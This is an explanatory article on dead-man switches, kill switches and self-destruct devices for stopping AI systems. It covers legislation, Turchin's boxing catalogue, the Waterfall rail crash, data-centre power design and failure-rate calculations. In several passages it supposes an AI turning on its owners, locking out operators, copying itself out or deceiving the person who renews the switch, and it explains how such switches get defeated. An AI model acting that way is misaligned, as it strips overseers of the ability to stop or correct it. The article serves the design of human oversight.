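# Dead-man switches and self-destruct devices for AI systems

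## What these devices are and where the idea came from

A dead-man switch stops a machine unless a person keeps renewing a signal. In an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it would cut the computers' power or revoke their permission to run unless somebody reset a timer or sent a fresh approval at set intervals. A self-destruct device makes hardware or stored data permanently unusable by setting off an explosive charge, firing an electromagnetic pulse or erasing the keys that unlock encrypted data. Railways have long used dead-man switches, and rocket ranges have long used destruct charges. Writers on AI safety have proposed both devices as a last resort against a system its operators can no longer correct by ordinary means.

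### Stopping on a command, stopping on silence

Most public discussion concerns a simpler device, the kill switch, which stops a system when someone gives a command. For it to work, someone has to notice the danger, decide to act and get to the controls, and the command then has to reach the system and take effect. If any of these steps fails, the system keeps running.

Unlike a kill switch, a dead-man switch stops the machine by default. Each renewal lets the machine run for a limited period, called the renewal interval, and it stops at the end of that period unless another renewal has arrived. If the operator falls ill, an intruder locks the staff out or somebody cuts the cable, renewals stop arriving and the machine stops without anyone having to detect the problem. The drawbacks are that people must keep working to keep a healthy system running, and that a system that goes wrong just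 after a renewal can still run for almost the whole interval. A dead-man switch fails when it accepts a false renewal, whereas a kill switch fails when a genuine stop command doesn't get through.

People use "kill switch" and similar terms loosely. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a benchmark of ways to halt AI agents from outside, counts dead-man's controls as kill switches, along with emergency-stop buttons and the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor. USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* calls the term a "catch-all phrase" for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by an AI agent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Off Switch" to mean something much larger, the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting AI development worldwide.

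The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop inference (the running of a trained model to produce answers), cut off users and shut the whole system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these after a serious incident. These measures all work by command, so the bill does not require a dead-man switch in the strict sense, which would stop a system if the department or the company stopped sending a signal. The bill was still in committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

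Engineers call a device fail-safe when a fault or a lost signal leaves the system stopped. The usual method is to make the system need a constant supply of something to keep running. For example, an electrically held contact stays closed only while current flows, and a spring opens it when the current fails. A device without this property is not really a dead-man switch. If its timer has to send a "stop" message over a network, the machine keeps running when the network fails.

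A dead-man switch can also be designed to launch an attack when its operators fall silent. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, as a scheme to launch thousands of nuclear warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead or out of action. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, drawing on Nicholas Thompson's reporting in *Wired*, describes a less automatic version, in which launch authority passed to one man in a hidden bunker.

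### What there is to stop

A dead-man switch on a train only has to stop one set of wheels, but a running AI system has several parts, and stopping one may not affect the others.

Accelerators are the chips that train and run AI models, and data centres hold thousands of them. A model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. Operators keep backups of the weights, often at other sites. Cutting the power stops the computation but leaves the chips and weights intact, so anyone with access can restart the system. Destroying the chips prevents a restart at that site but doesn't affect backups elsewhere. Erasing the weights leaves the chips able to run other models.

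Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, told USA Today that an AI agent also has a harness, a small program that calls a model, supplies its memory and turns its answers into actions. He estimates that the harness is 20 to 30 lines of code. If one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can switch to another company's, so shutting down a model may not stop the agent.

These parts differ greatly in how easily they can be moved. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a forum essay, observes that a model can be copied and chips can be smuggled, whereas a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, cooling, transformers and a grid connection. This is the main reason most proposals attach the switch to a building or a chip. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that shutting down a single building "could be trivially easy" and might only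 require pulling a plug. The difficulty grows with the number of buildings. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that AI systems run across many data centres in different countries, and that these have backup systems designed to save work in progress when the power fails. Those backups would work against a switch that cuts only the mains supply.

### Three families of device

The proposals fall into three families, according to what the device takes away.

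| Family | What keeps the system running | What happens otherwise | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed power | A person resets a timer or switch in the electricity supply | The machines lose power | Chips and weights, ready for a restart |
| Renewed authorisation | A person or body issues a licence, a signed message that lets a chip do a limited amount of further work | The chips have power but stop calculating | Chips and weights, ready for a new licence |
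| Destruction | No one triggers the device, or renewals keep it from firing | A charge, a pulse or the erasure of keys ruins hardware or data | Only what lay outside the device's reach |

Destruction is an effect, while the other two are triggers. Either a command or a missed renewal can set off a self-destruct device. Using a missed renewal is the most drastic arrangement, because an owner who forgot to renew would lose the hardware or the model.

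Whether the stop is reversible also affects what investigators can learn, because destroying the weights would destroy evidence. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would instead require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the weights and the system's operating records, and the government would then check compliance by audit or inspection.

### The idea in writing on AI

Early discussion in AI research focused on shutdown by human command. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) argued that without a theoretical guarantee against harmful behaviour, autonomous systems may always need a human overseer with a kill switch, the "big red button". Its examples of what could go wrong were modest: a wrong or corrupted objective, or a system that had learned to act poorly.

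A fuller catalogue came from Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*. Alexey Turchin set out to collect every known idea for "boxing" an AI, that is, confining it so that it cannot act on the world without permission, and he gathered more than 50. His rule for shutdown is that a trigger should always stop the AI until its human owners decide to restart it. Under that rule he lists eight ways to turn an AI off:

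- a "safe mode" routine inside the AI, like the one on a spacecraft;
- a separate program on the same computer, out of the AI's ordinary reach;
- a hardware add-on that reads the AI's behaviour and can switch it off physically;
- a power plug for the whole computer, under remote human control or cutting out unless humans confirm, say, every hour;
- a "digital bomb", a piece of code that halts the AI when the AI reads it;
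- a "physical bomb" that destroys the computer, perhaps by a strong electromagnetic pulse or even a nuclear explosion;
- withdrawal of essential remote services, such as digital permissions, updates or clock signals;
- a worldwide shutdown of the internet and electricity.

Turchin's list includes all three families. The hourly plug is renewed power, the withdrawal of digital permissions comes close to renewed authorisation, and the bomb is destruction. He gives each a line or two and says that he leaves out technical details and ignores cost, so the list is evidence that someone had thought of these devices, but not that they would work. He adds that cloud computing is making every kind of shutdown harder, since only Amazon, for example, can turn off Amazon's cloud.

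The list belongs to a larger scheme, which Turchin borrows from nuclear power plants. A plant has four levels of defence: a physical design that makes a runaway reaction difficult, emergency systems that shut the reactor down at the first sign of trouble, further systems that limit the damage if that fails, and a containment building and exclusion zone to deal with whatever escapes. His four levels for AI are a safe design, active monitoring with circuit breakers, isolation from the outside world, and remote measures against an AI that has already got out. The hourly plug and the bomb are among the circuit breakers at the second level. That level is meant to catch the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI begins to act against its owners. Turchin suggests that there may be a short period, which might last only a millisecond, between the AI's first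 thought of rebellion and its first success in hiding such thoughts. An hourly confirmation is far too slow to catch that, but it can limit how long a system runs after its overseers have lost touch with it.

Other writers soon developed the renewal principle. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, described a switch in every digital device that would act on a broadcast "kill" signal, or on its own if it stopped receiving a regular "All-OK signal". This design combines a kill switch with a dead-man switch. Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposed making AI systems depend on cryptographic tokens that expire after a short time, so that the issuer could shut down all the systems by issuing no more tokens. The paper compares this to laboratory bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, which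 die if they escape. By 2024, a group from universities and industry had proposed a certificate inside the chip that a regulator might have to renew periodically, as HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* reported.

Advocates of dead-man switches argue that they protect against dangers nobody foresaw. A dead-man switch fires unless someone confirms that all is well, whereas a tripwire, such as a monitor that looks for attempts to copy the weights, fires only if its designers anticipated the right warning sign. In the simplest version, a mechanical timer cuts the power to a cluster of accelerators unless a person resets it, perhaps once a week. If an AI took control of the cluster and locked out its operators, the takeover would end when the timer ran out.

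The main objection is that the switch works only on machines that have one. For it to be effective, the developer could never publish the weights or let them run on other hardware, and would have to prevent the AI from copying itself out or persuading a person to do it. Critics say that anyone who could guarantee all that would probably have solved the problem of making AI do what people want, and would not need the switch. Advocates concede the point for a superintelligence and intend the device for the less capable systems that come before it. They add that losing a large data centre would weaken a system even if part of it survived elsewhere. The concession is sensible, but the objection is slightly overstated. Keeping a large file inside a building is a security problem with partial solutions, and an operator might still want to stop a system too weak to defeat them.

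### How such a device goes wrong

A switch can fail in two ways. In a missed stop, the system keeps running when the switch should have stopped it, because a contact welds shut, a backup generator takes over, or a clerk sends the renewal without checking anything. In a needless stop, the switch halts a system that should have kept running, because the operator overslept or a network link dropped. Reducing one kind of failure tends to increase the other. For example, a shorter renewal interval leaves a rogue system less time but gives people more chances to forget to renew.

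Needless stops are more serious when other services depend on the system, and the House bill requires the government to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes a small example from June 2026 that involved no switch of this kind. The U.S. Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for every customer until 1 July, including many whom the order did not cover.

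An obvious response to missed stops is to install several safeguards, which helps as long as they fail separately. In a common-cause failure, one fault or one actor disables several at once. Turchin mentions the Fukushima plant, where the pools of spent fuel were inside the reactor building, so the meltdown affected them too. A data centre could repeat the mistake by putting the power timer, the licence server and the destruct command under one administrator's password. Similarly, if one operator sends every renewal, anyone who deceives that operator defeats every switch.

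Turchin thinks that anyone who needs the isolation level has most likely failed already, and he gives it "something like 10 per cent probability" of stopping a hostile AI. Elsewhere he supposes that each of about 30 measures fails nine times in ten, and calculates a 4.2 per cent chance that all of them fail together. Neither figure is based on data. The increase from a one-in-ten chance of success for a single measure to about 96 per cent for the whole set depends entirely on assuming that the measures are independent. Turchin notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, opposed multiplying probabilities in this way, and he gives a reason of his own against it. The chance of getting past each barrier depends on the agent's ability, so a capable AI is a common cause of failure, and one with enough ability will get past all the barriers or find a way round them.

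Turchin therefore concludes that the full set of measures might add some safety with an AI at or below roughly human level, and might help keep such an AI from improving itself into something stronger, but would not contain a superintelligence. Even the limited benefit assumes that the AI is a single program locked in one computer. He expects the measures to fail against a system that spreads across many machines or has human partners working for it.

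## Power that stays on only while a person renews it

Turchin's hourly confirmation applies an old idea from machinery. Train drivers and robot programmers have long used controls that pass power only while a person keeps doing something. These controls come in several versions, each meant to correct a fault in a simpler one.

### The driver's pedal and the vigilance device

The simplest version is a spring-loaded pedal or handle that a train driver must hold down for the train to draw power. When he lets go, the spring pushes it back, the motors lose power and the brakes come on. This protects passengers if he collapses away from the controls, but not if he collapses onto them.

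Sydney's Tangara suburban trains, which entered service in 1988, had a pedal that partly covered both cases. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation Final Report*, the driver had to hold the pedal in a central position, and too little or too much pressure would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. He could instead keep the T-shaped power handle twisted, so he was able to rest either his hand or his feet.

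A driver can keep a pedal of this kind engaged for hours with steady pressure. A vigilance device instead requires new responses, and brakes the train if the driver neither performs certain driving tasks nor acknowledges a prompt within a set time. The typical cycle is a waiting period, a warning light, a warning sound and then the brakes. In newer, task-linked versions, ordinary driving actions count as responses and the timing depends on the train's speed.

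A vigilance device can therefore catch a dead weight on the pedal, but it responds only at the end of its cycle, later than a pedal, which responds the moment a foot lifts. Railways often combine the two. ARTC's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005), from the company that runs much of Australia's interstate track, lists one system with a pedal or handle and a train stop, which is trackside equipment that brakes a train passing a signal at danger. Another adds task-linked vigilance. The standard also requires the safety system to be working before the train can start.

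### The grip that stops on a squeeze

With industrial robots, the person at risk is often frightened rather than unconscious. OSHA, the U.S. workplace safety agency, notes in its technical manual that people programming a robot's movements may have to stand within reach of the arm while it has power. They move the arm with a handheld control called a teach pendant, at no more than 250 millimetres per second.

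A simple hold-to-run button on the pendant would stop the robot if the programmer let go, but a startled person may clench instead. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a manufacturer's guide, explains that nobody can predict which will happen. A three-position switch stops the robot in both cases. Its contact is open when there is no pressure, closes under a light squeeze to allow movement, and opens again under a hard squeeze. The contact also stays open while the hand relaxes from a hard squeeze, so the robot doesn't start moving as the switch passes back through the middle position.

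American robot safety rules require an enabling switch to stop the robot whether a person releases it or squeezes it past the middle position. *Operation of enabling switches*, a manufacturer's document, reproduces the wording of the standard. According to a note to the rule, tests have shown that people may do either in an emergency.

The switch can fail, for instance if a contact sticks closed. IDEC addresses this by duplicating the contacts and connecting them to a safety controller that can detect a fault, so that the switch meets the standard of the door interlocks it temporarily replaces. OSHA lists the lack of an enabling device as one possible cause of an accident in which a robot struck a worker during programming.

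The meaning of "stop" also varies. Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions* describes a pendant on which letting go of the buttons stops the robot arm but leaves it powered with its brakes released. The buttons work only in manual mode, and in automatic mode the robot moves without anyone holding them. An AI switch would need the same details specified, because a paused system that still has power may be much easier to restart than one whose power supply is disconnected.

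### Waterfall, 31 January 2003

The best-documented failure of a dead-man switch happened south of Sydney, in New South Wales. Shortly before 7.13 in the morning, a four-car Tangara train left Waterfall station for Port Kembla with 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. The driver applied full power soon after the train cleared the platform. Drivers normally shut off the power on that downhill stretch, coast, and brake for a left-hand bend with a limit of 60 km/h. The train kept accelerating and reached the bend at about 117 km/h, above the speed of about 110 km/h at which it would overturn. It rolled onto its side and hit steel masts and a rock cutting, killing the driver and six passengers.

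The NSW Ministry of Transport investigators thought the driver had very probably become incapacitated, possibly because of a heart problem. A separate Special Commission of Inquiry concluded that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest, and that the weight of his legs had held the pedal in its set position after he collapsed.

The investigators tested the parts of the dead-man system after the crash and found that they worked as designed. To see how the pedal could have stayed down, they asked three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight to feign incapacity in a simulator. They then repeated some of the tests in the non-driving cab of a real train. A person of more than 110 kg with both feet well forward held the pedal in position with the weight of his legs alone. A man of the driver's build could do so with one foot if he crossed his legs. Wedging a knee under the desk or a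 shoe under the foot heater also held it down. A limp hand could keep the handle twisted, but not reliably.

Measurements of the pedal forces help to explain this. On the crashed train and five others, it took 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of four to six kilograms. The specification gave no minimum for the release force. A driver whose muscles went slack could therefore press much more lightly than before and still keep the train running. The pedal also had an upper limit, but the weight of his legs fell within the permitted range.

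State Rail, the operator, had known about the weakness for 14 years. In November 1988 one of its instructors warned in a memo that, with his feet well forward, his legs were heavy enough to keep the pedal set while the train was under power. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it couldn't reproduce the effect. In 1991 it accepted that the effect was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. The driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg. Letters, risk assessments and proposals for a vigilance device followed over the next 12 years, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had improved the pedal's safety function.

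Some drivers had also learned to defeat the pedal on purpose. Drivers told investigators that colleagues wedged the handle of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal. The investigators found matching wear marks in the crashed train's rear cab and in all 29 other cars they sampled. In eight of these, somebody had added a gum-like substance, apparently to help the flag handle grip. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, so the marks don't show how many drivers did this. There were also reports of elastic bands and bags on the twist handle.

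The guard was supposed to be the second line of defence, but he didn't use the emergency brake in his compartment. State Rail had never trained guards to recognise a speeding train, some guards were reluctant to challenge a driver, and this one was probably very tired. He realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, which was too late.

A vigilance device would probably have prevented the crash. About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last likely action and the train reaching a signal near the bend. A study for the Special Commission found that the type of device already fitted to some of State Rail's intercity trains would have slowed the train below its overturning speed in time. The Ministry's investigators warned against relying on vigilance devices to do this, because on other stretches of track a train could reach a dangerous speed within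 even the shortest vigilance cycle. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, reported after another rail accident that the weight of a driver's lower leg can hold a dead-man pedal at the right pressure. It also cautioned that vigilance controls may work less well on busy city lines, where trains run close together and drivers already have a lot to do.

### A sign of attention

The Tangara pedal measured whether the force on a plate lay between two limits. State Rail treated a force within those limits as proof that an alert driver was in charge. It also assumed that the dead-man system was infallible when it built other safeguards, including its medical standards for drivers. The measurement usually matched the driver's condition, but it did not when his heart stopped, which was the kind of emergency the device was meant to detect.

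Any renewal switch can only detect a physical or electronic sign that someone is paying attention. For an AI system, the sign might be a turned key, a pressed button or a password, none of which shows that the person has looked at what the system is doing. An operator who gets tired of resetting a timer could write a short script to do it. The person most likely to defeat the switch may be a conscientious employee trying to avoid a needless stop.

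The switch could borrow from the vigilance device by requiring a different response each time, such as a reading from an instrument that the AI system can't alter, so that a fixed input would no longer work. This would make absent-minded renewal less likely, but it couldn't show that the operator understood the reading, and an attentive operator whom the system had deceived would still pass the test.

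The Waterfall accident also shows how a dead-man switch can be inadequately tested. An engineer checked the Tangara pedal every 90 days, and the only method on record was to press it until an indicator light came on. That showed the pedal could let the train move, but not that it would stop the train when a driver went limp. The equivalent mistake in a data centre would be to check that a renewal resets the timer without letting the timer run out. Testing the switch properly requires withholding the renewal and confirming that the computers lose power, which means a planned outage.

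### Following the power through a data centre

A train has one place where cutting the power reliably stops the motors. Owners of data centres spend heavily to build them without such a place, so that no single failure interrupts the supply.

Power usually arrives from the grid at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers for large currents, distributes the power around the site. The switchgear can also take power from on-site generators, usually diesel. The power next goes to an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries with electronics that takes over at once when the incoming power fails. Distribution panels then feed the racks that hold the accelerators. Many servers have two power supplies on separate routes, so that technicians can shut one route down for repairs.

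If someone opens a switch on the grid feed, the batteries pick up the load without a break and can typically carry it for several minutes. The generators start within seconds and take over well before the batteries run flat. Their fuel often lasts a day or more, and a tanker can deliver more. The AI system keeps running throughout. A site without generators would stop once its batteries ran down.

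| Where the switch opens the circuit | What still feeds the computers | Roughly how long they run |
|---|---|---|
| On the grid feed | Batteries, then generators | Days, or as long as fuel arrives |
| After the generators join, before the batteries | Batteries | Minutes |
| After the batteries, on every route to the racks | Nothing, unless the racks have batteries of their own | Less than a second, or minutes with rack batteries |

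If a switch on the grid feed requires hourly confirmation, a site with enough generator fuel could still run for several days after the confirmations stop. To cut power on time, the switch has to sit after the last source of stored energy, which in most buildings means between the central batteries and the racks. Some newer designs put batteries inside the racks, so the switch would have to sit after those too or disconnect them at the same time.

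A normally energised contactor is well suited to this job. It is a heavy-duty switch that stays closed only while it receives a small control current. A timer supplies that current, and each renewal restarts the timer. The contactor opens when the timer runs out. It also opens if the timer loses power or someone cuts the control wire, which makes it fail-safe.

If each contactor carried one megawatt, a 100-megawatt data centre with two power routes to every rack would need about 200 contactors, 100 for each route. To cut the power, all of them have to open, because a server with one live supply keeps working. Each contactor can also fail and shut down a healthy system.

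A bypass can also defeat the timer. Electricians commonly wire one around the batteries to service them without an outage, and a bypass around the contactors would be just as convenient. If anyone left it closed, the computers would keep running after the timer ran out and the contactors opened. The wiring therefore needs inspection after every repair.

The circuit should also stay open when power returns. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker tripped a power switch by mistake and the robot struck a colleague who was servicing it. OSHA comments that turning on power shouldn't make a robot move. Servers can start by themselves when power returns and may then reload the software they were running. A switch meant to keep an AI system off would need a latch that a person must reset by hand.

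### Emergency power-off buttons

Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button, usually a large red one near the door. It disconnects the equipment so that staff can escape an electrical fault or firefighters can work safely. Because it can also cut off the backup batteries, it is far more effective at stopping computation than a switch on the grid feed.

The button is a kill switch, however, because someone must be there to press it. Many of these buttons are also not fail-safe. In a common design, pressing the button sends current to a coil that trips the circuit breaker, so if a wire breaks or the control supply fails, pressing it does nothing and the computers keep running. A dead-man version would need the opposite design, in which losing the control current trips the breaker.

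People also press emergency power-off buttons by accident. In January 2005 the blogging site LiveJournal went offline after another customer at its data centre pressed one. The site had paid for backup power, but the button is designed to cut that too. Operators fit covers and warning signs to prevent such mistakes, but every added obstacle slightly slows a real emergency stop. A dead-man switch has no button to press by accident, but the power would also go off if someone forgot to renew it.

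The buttons are crude tools for AI oversight because they cut power to a whole room or building, where a suspect model may share hardware with systems that handle hospital records or bank payments. To stop only that model, the owner would have to put its hardware on separate circuits in advance.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas law requires a means of disconnecting large new users of electricity. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, requires data centres and other large, non-critical customers on the main Texas grid to accept cuts during "firm load shed", according to Utility Dive. These are forced disconnections that the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), orders when supply can't meet demand.

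The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025) requires each utility that serves customers at transmission voltage, the high voltage of long-distance lines, to have a protocol for cutting those customers' load during firm load shed. Any necessary equipment must be in place before the customer connects. Where feasible, the utility must confer with the customer to coordinate the cut.

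According to the law firm Butler Snow's summary, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the disconnection duty covers all non-critical loads that take power at transmission voltage and connect after 31 December 2025. Data centres already connected by then are not covered. The law's 75-megawatt threshold applies to other provisions. It is the minimum size for a voluntary scheme in which customers reduce their demand on request, and the size at which new loads must meet connection standards.

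According to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026), the state's Public Utility Commission voted to publish a draft rule for those standards on 12 March 2026, almost nine months after the law took effect. The draft covers financial commitments and disclosure, and is meant to avoid building power lines for projects that never materialise and to help ERCOT plan.

The law's provisions all aim to keep the grid stable, which limits what they could do about a dangerous AI system. ERCOT needs a data centre to stop drawing power from the grid, whether or not its computers keep running. Under the voluntary scheme, customers may ramp down or switch to backup generation. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of an earlier version, written for a House committee, describes an emergency power to make large customers either start their on-site generators or reduce their load. Under that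 version, a data centre could have complied fully while running every accelerator on diesel.

Senate Bill 6 is still a useful precedent because it shows that a legislature can require disconnection equipment before a large customer connects, when installing it is cheapest and the customer has the most reason to agree. An AI version would need a different trigger and would also have to cut off power from backup generators.

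### Energy as a separate layer

Supporters of using energy in AI oversight claim only that a physical control over electricity would have partly different weaknesses from software controls, company policies, cloud rules and restrictions on chips. If the same software manages a model's permissions, its monitoring, the cooling and the restart procedure, one intruder might defeat them all, but a breaker that a person opens by hand would still work.

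Electricity providers have already singled out computing loads for interruption, though not because of dangerous software. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian public utility, has a tariff for cryptocurrency mining that lets it reduce a customer's covered demand to 5 per cent of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's state electricity provider cut off cryptocurrency miners when its grid was under strain.

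Modern switchgear often takes commands over a network, which makes the separation less secure than it sounds. Attackers have already targeted equipment of this type with the TRITON malware, which was designed to manipulate the safety systems that shut down industrial plants. To avoid a common-cause failure, a data centre's breakers would need hard-wired controls and a person on site who can open them without going through a computer.

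On-site generation is the greater weakness. Some data centres have arranged their own gas turbines or other private supplies instead of waiting for a grid connection. Cutting a grid feed won't stop such a site, and the electricity regulator may have no authority over it. Governments could extend the rules to generators and fuel supplies, but shutting off a gas pipeline may also cut off other customers, and a site could keep running on diesel it had already stored.

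An owner who wants a dead-man switch can make it work despite on-site generation by putting contactors after the batteries, where they will cut off grid, diesel and gas-turbine power alike. On-site generation is an obstacle to a government facing an owner who refuses to cooperate or has lost control of the building, because the government's easiest point of access is the grid connection. To cut off backup power as well, officials would need to know beforehand what backup a site has and who can turn it off. Senate Bill 6 makes a small start on this. According to Butler Snow, it requires large customers to disclose whether they have on-site backup generation for half or more of their load.

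## How often a renewal switch fails, and in which direction

The owner of a dead-man switch can estimate in advance how often it will stop a healthy system and how often it will fail to stop a dangerous one. The calculation is simple, and its results depend mostly on the error rates used for hardware and people. Hardware error rates are low, and engineers know them fairly well. Experiments suggest that people make errors much more often.

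### How long the system runs on

Run-on time is the time from the last renewal to the moment computation stops:

run-on time = renewal interval + grace period + battery time

During the grace period, an alarm sounds and a late renewal still counts. The battery time is how long stored energy keeps the computers running after the switch opens. With a renewal interval of 60 minutes, a grace period of 5 minutes and a battery time of 10 minutes, the run-on time is 60 + 5 + 10 = 75 minutes.

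A system can run for all 75 minutes if it goes wrong immediately after a renewal, but for only 15 if it goes wrong just before the next renewal is due. If the trouble is equally likely to start at any moment, an average of 30 minutes remains until the next renewal, so the system runs for an average of 30 + 5 + 10 = 45 minutes. Putting the switch after the batteries would cut each figure by 10 minutes.

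These figures assume that the operator refuses the next renewal. Let q be the chance that the operator renews when they should have refused. If each renewal is an independent chance to notice the problem, the operator will make q/(1 − q) wrong renewals on average before refusing, and each one adds an hour. A q of one in ten adds about 7 minutes to the average, and a q of nine in ten adds nine hours.

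### Forgotten renewals

A switch that must be renewed every hour needs 8,760 renewals a year. If the operators miss one in 1,000, the switch will stop a healthy system about 9 times a year. That miss rate is an assumption, and may be too low because someone has to renew the switch in the middle of the night.

The table shows the effect of other intervals, with the same miss rate, grace period and batteries.

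| Renewal interval | Needless stops a year | Longest run after going wrong | Average run after going wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 35 | 30 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 8.8 | 75 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 1 day | 0.4 | 24¼ hours | 12¼ hours |
| 1 week | 0.05 | 7 days | 3½ days |

The grace period reduces needless stops while adding less run-on time than a longer interval would. If the alarm prompts a late renewal in nine out of ten cases where the operator forgot, needless stops fall from 8.8 a year to about 0.9, and run-on time increases by 5 minutes. To get the same reduction by lengthening the interval, the owner would have to set it to ten hours.

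### How many people must renew

If either of two people can renew, the system stops needlessly only when both miss the same renewal, which happens once in a million renewals, or about 0.009 times a year. If both must renew, a lapse by either stops the system, and needless stops rise to about 17.5 a year.

Letting either person renew makes missed stops more likely, however, because one careless or deceived person can keep a dangerous system running even if the other refuses. If each person independently has a one in ten chance of renewing wrongly, the chance of a wrongful renewal is 19 per cent when either can renew and 1 per cent when both must.

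The same reasoning works for any rule that requires renewals from at least k of n people. Let p be the chance that a person misses a renewal, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k people from n. When p and q are small, the chances at each renewal are roughly:

needless stop ≈ C(n, k − 1) × p^(n − k + 1)

missed stop ≈ C(n, k) × q^k

The table gives exact results for p = 0.001 and q = 0.1.

| Renewals required | Needless stops a year | Chance of a missed stop at each renewal |
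|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 8.8 | 10% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.009 | 19% |
| 2 of 2 | 17.5 | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03 | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00009 | 0.9% |

A two-of-three rule fails less often than a single person in both directions, but it requires three people on duty around the clock. The figures also depend on people making mistakes independently, which they often won't. If one miss in ten has a cause that affects everyone, such as a dead network link or a fire drill, the either-person rule gives about 0.9 needless stops a year, a hundred times the figure in the table.

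### Faults that nobody sees

The hardware can also fail. A contactor that has welded shut looks exactly like a working one until somebody tries to open it. Engineers estimate the risk from such hidden faults with a standard approximation, which Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive for safety systems in general. Let λ be the number of hidden faults per hour and τ the number of hours between tests. The chance that a fault appears before the next test is about λτ. At a random moment, half the test interval has passed on average, so the chance that the switch is already dead is:

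chance of a missed stop ≈ λτ/2

With one fault per million hours and a test every year, the chance that the switch fails when needed is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, which is about 0.0044, or one in 230. Monthly tests would cut that chance to a twelfth, but each full test requires a planned outage.

A needless stop also tests the contactors, as long as someone checks that every rack lost power. With nine such stops a year at random times, the chance of a hidden fault would be about 0.001.

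The owner could also put a second switch on the same line, so that either one can cut the power. At time t after a test, the chance that both have failed is (λt)², and this averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval. That comes to 0.000026, or about one failure in 39,000.

This figure is too good, because it ignores common-cause failure. Two contactors from the same batch may share a defect, and one careless electrician may bypass both. Engineers allow for this with a "beta factor", the share of hidden faults that disable both switches at once. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives a compact version, in which P is the figure for a single switch and β is the beta factor:

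chance of a missed stop ≈ (4/3)P² + βP

With a common-cause share of 10 per cent, the result is 0.000026 + 0.00044, or about 0.00046. Common-cause failures account for 94 per cent of it. The second switch makes the system about 9 times as reliable, not 170 times as calculated without common cause. A third identical switch would hardly help. Halving the common-cause share, perhaps by buying the second contactor from another maker and having another team maintain it, would nearly halve the total.

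### Two hundred contactors

These results are for a single line. The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier needs about 200 contactors, all of which must open. If each has a 0.0044 chance of being stuck, and they fail independently, there is about a 58 per cent chance that at least one is stuck. On average, about one of the 200 would be stuck, and the servers on its line would keep running.

One line staying live may be tolerable if the aim is to cripple a system that needs the whole building, but not if the servers on that line can run a copy of the model. Putting two contactors in series on every line lowers the chance that some line stays live to about 9 per cent, but it also means there are 400 contactors to test, each of which can open by accident.

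### What the safety standard would say

IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, grades them by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. For systems that rarely have to act, each level corresponds to a range for the average chance of failing when needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the ranges.

| Safety integrity level | Average chance of failing when needed | Equivalent reduction in risk |
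|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

By this measure alone, the single switch falls in level 2 and the pair in level 3. If one live line counts as a failure, the full set of 200 single contactors does not reach level 1. With two contactors on each line, the set just reaches level 1.

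The usual models assume at most one demand a year, according to *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015). That seems reasonable for an AI system whose owner hopes never to need the switch. When demands come more often, engineers can instead use the average frequency of dangerous failures, which Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Calculation of PFH*.

The result also depends heavily on how many hidden faults the tests find. Moving a valve and timing it, for example, will not reveal an internal leak. The 61508 Association calculates the effect for a system that closes valves to protect industrial equipment from excess pressure. The system has three pressure sensors, duplicate or triplicate electronics and two valves. If the yearly tests find every hidden fault, it reduces risk by a factor of 717. If they find only 85 per cent of valve faults, 90 per cent of sensor faults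 and 98 per cent of electronics faults, the factor drops to 295.

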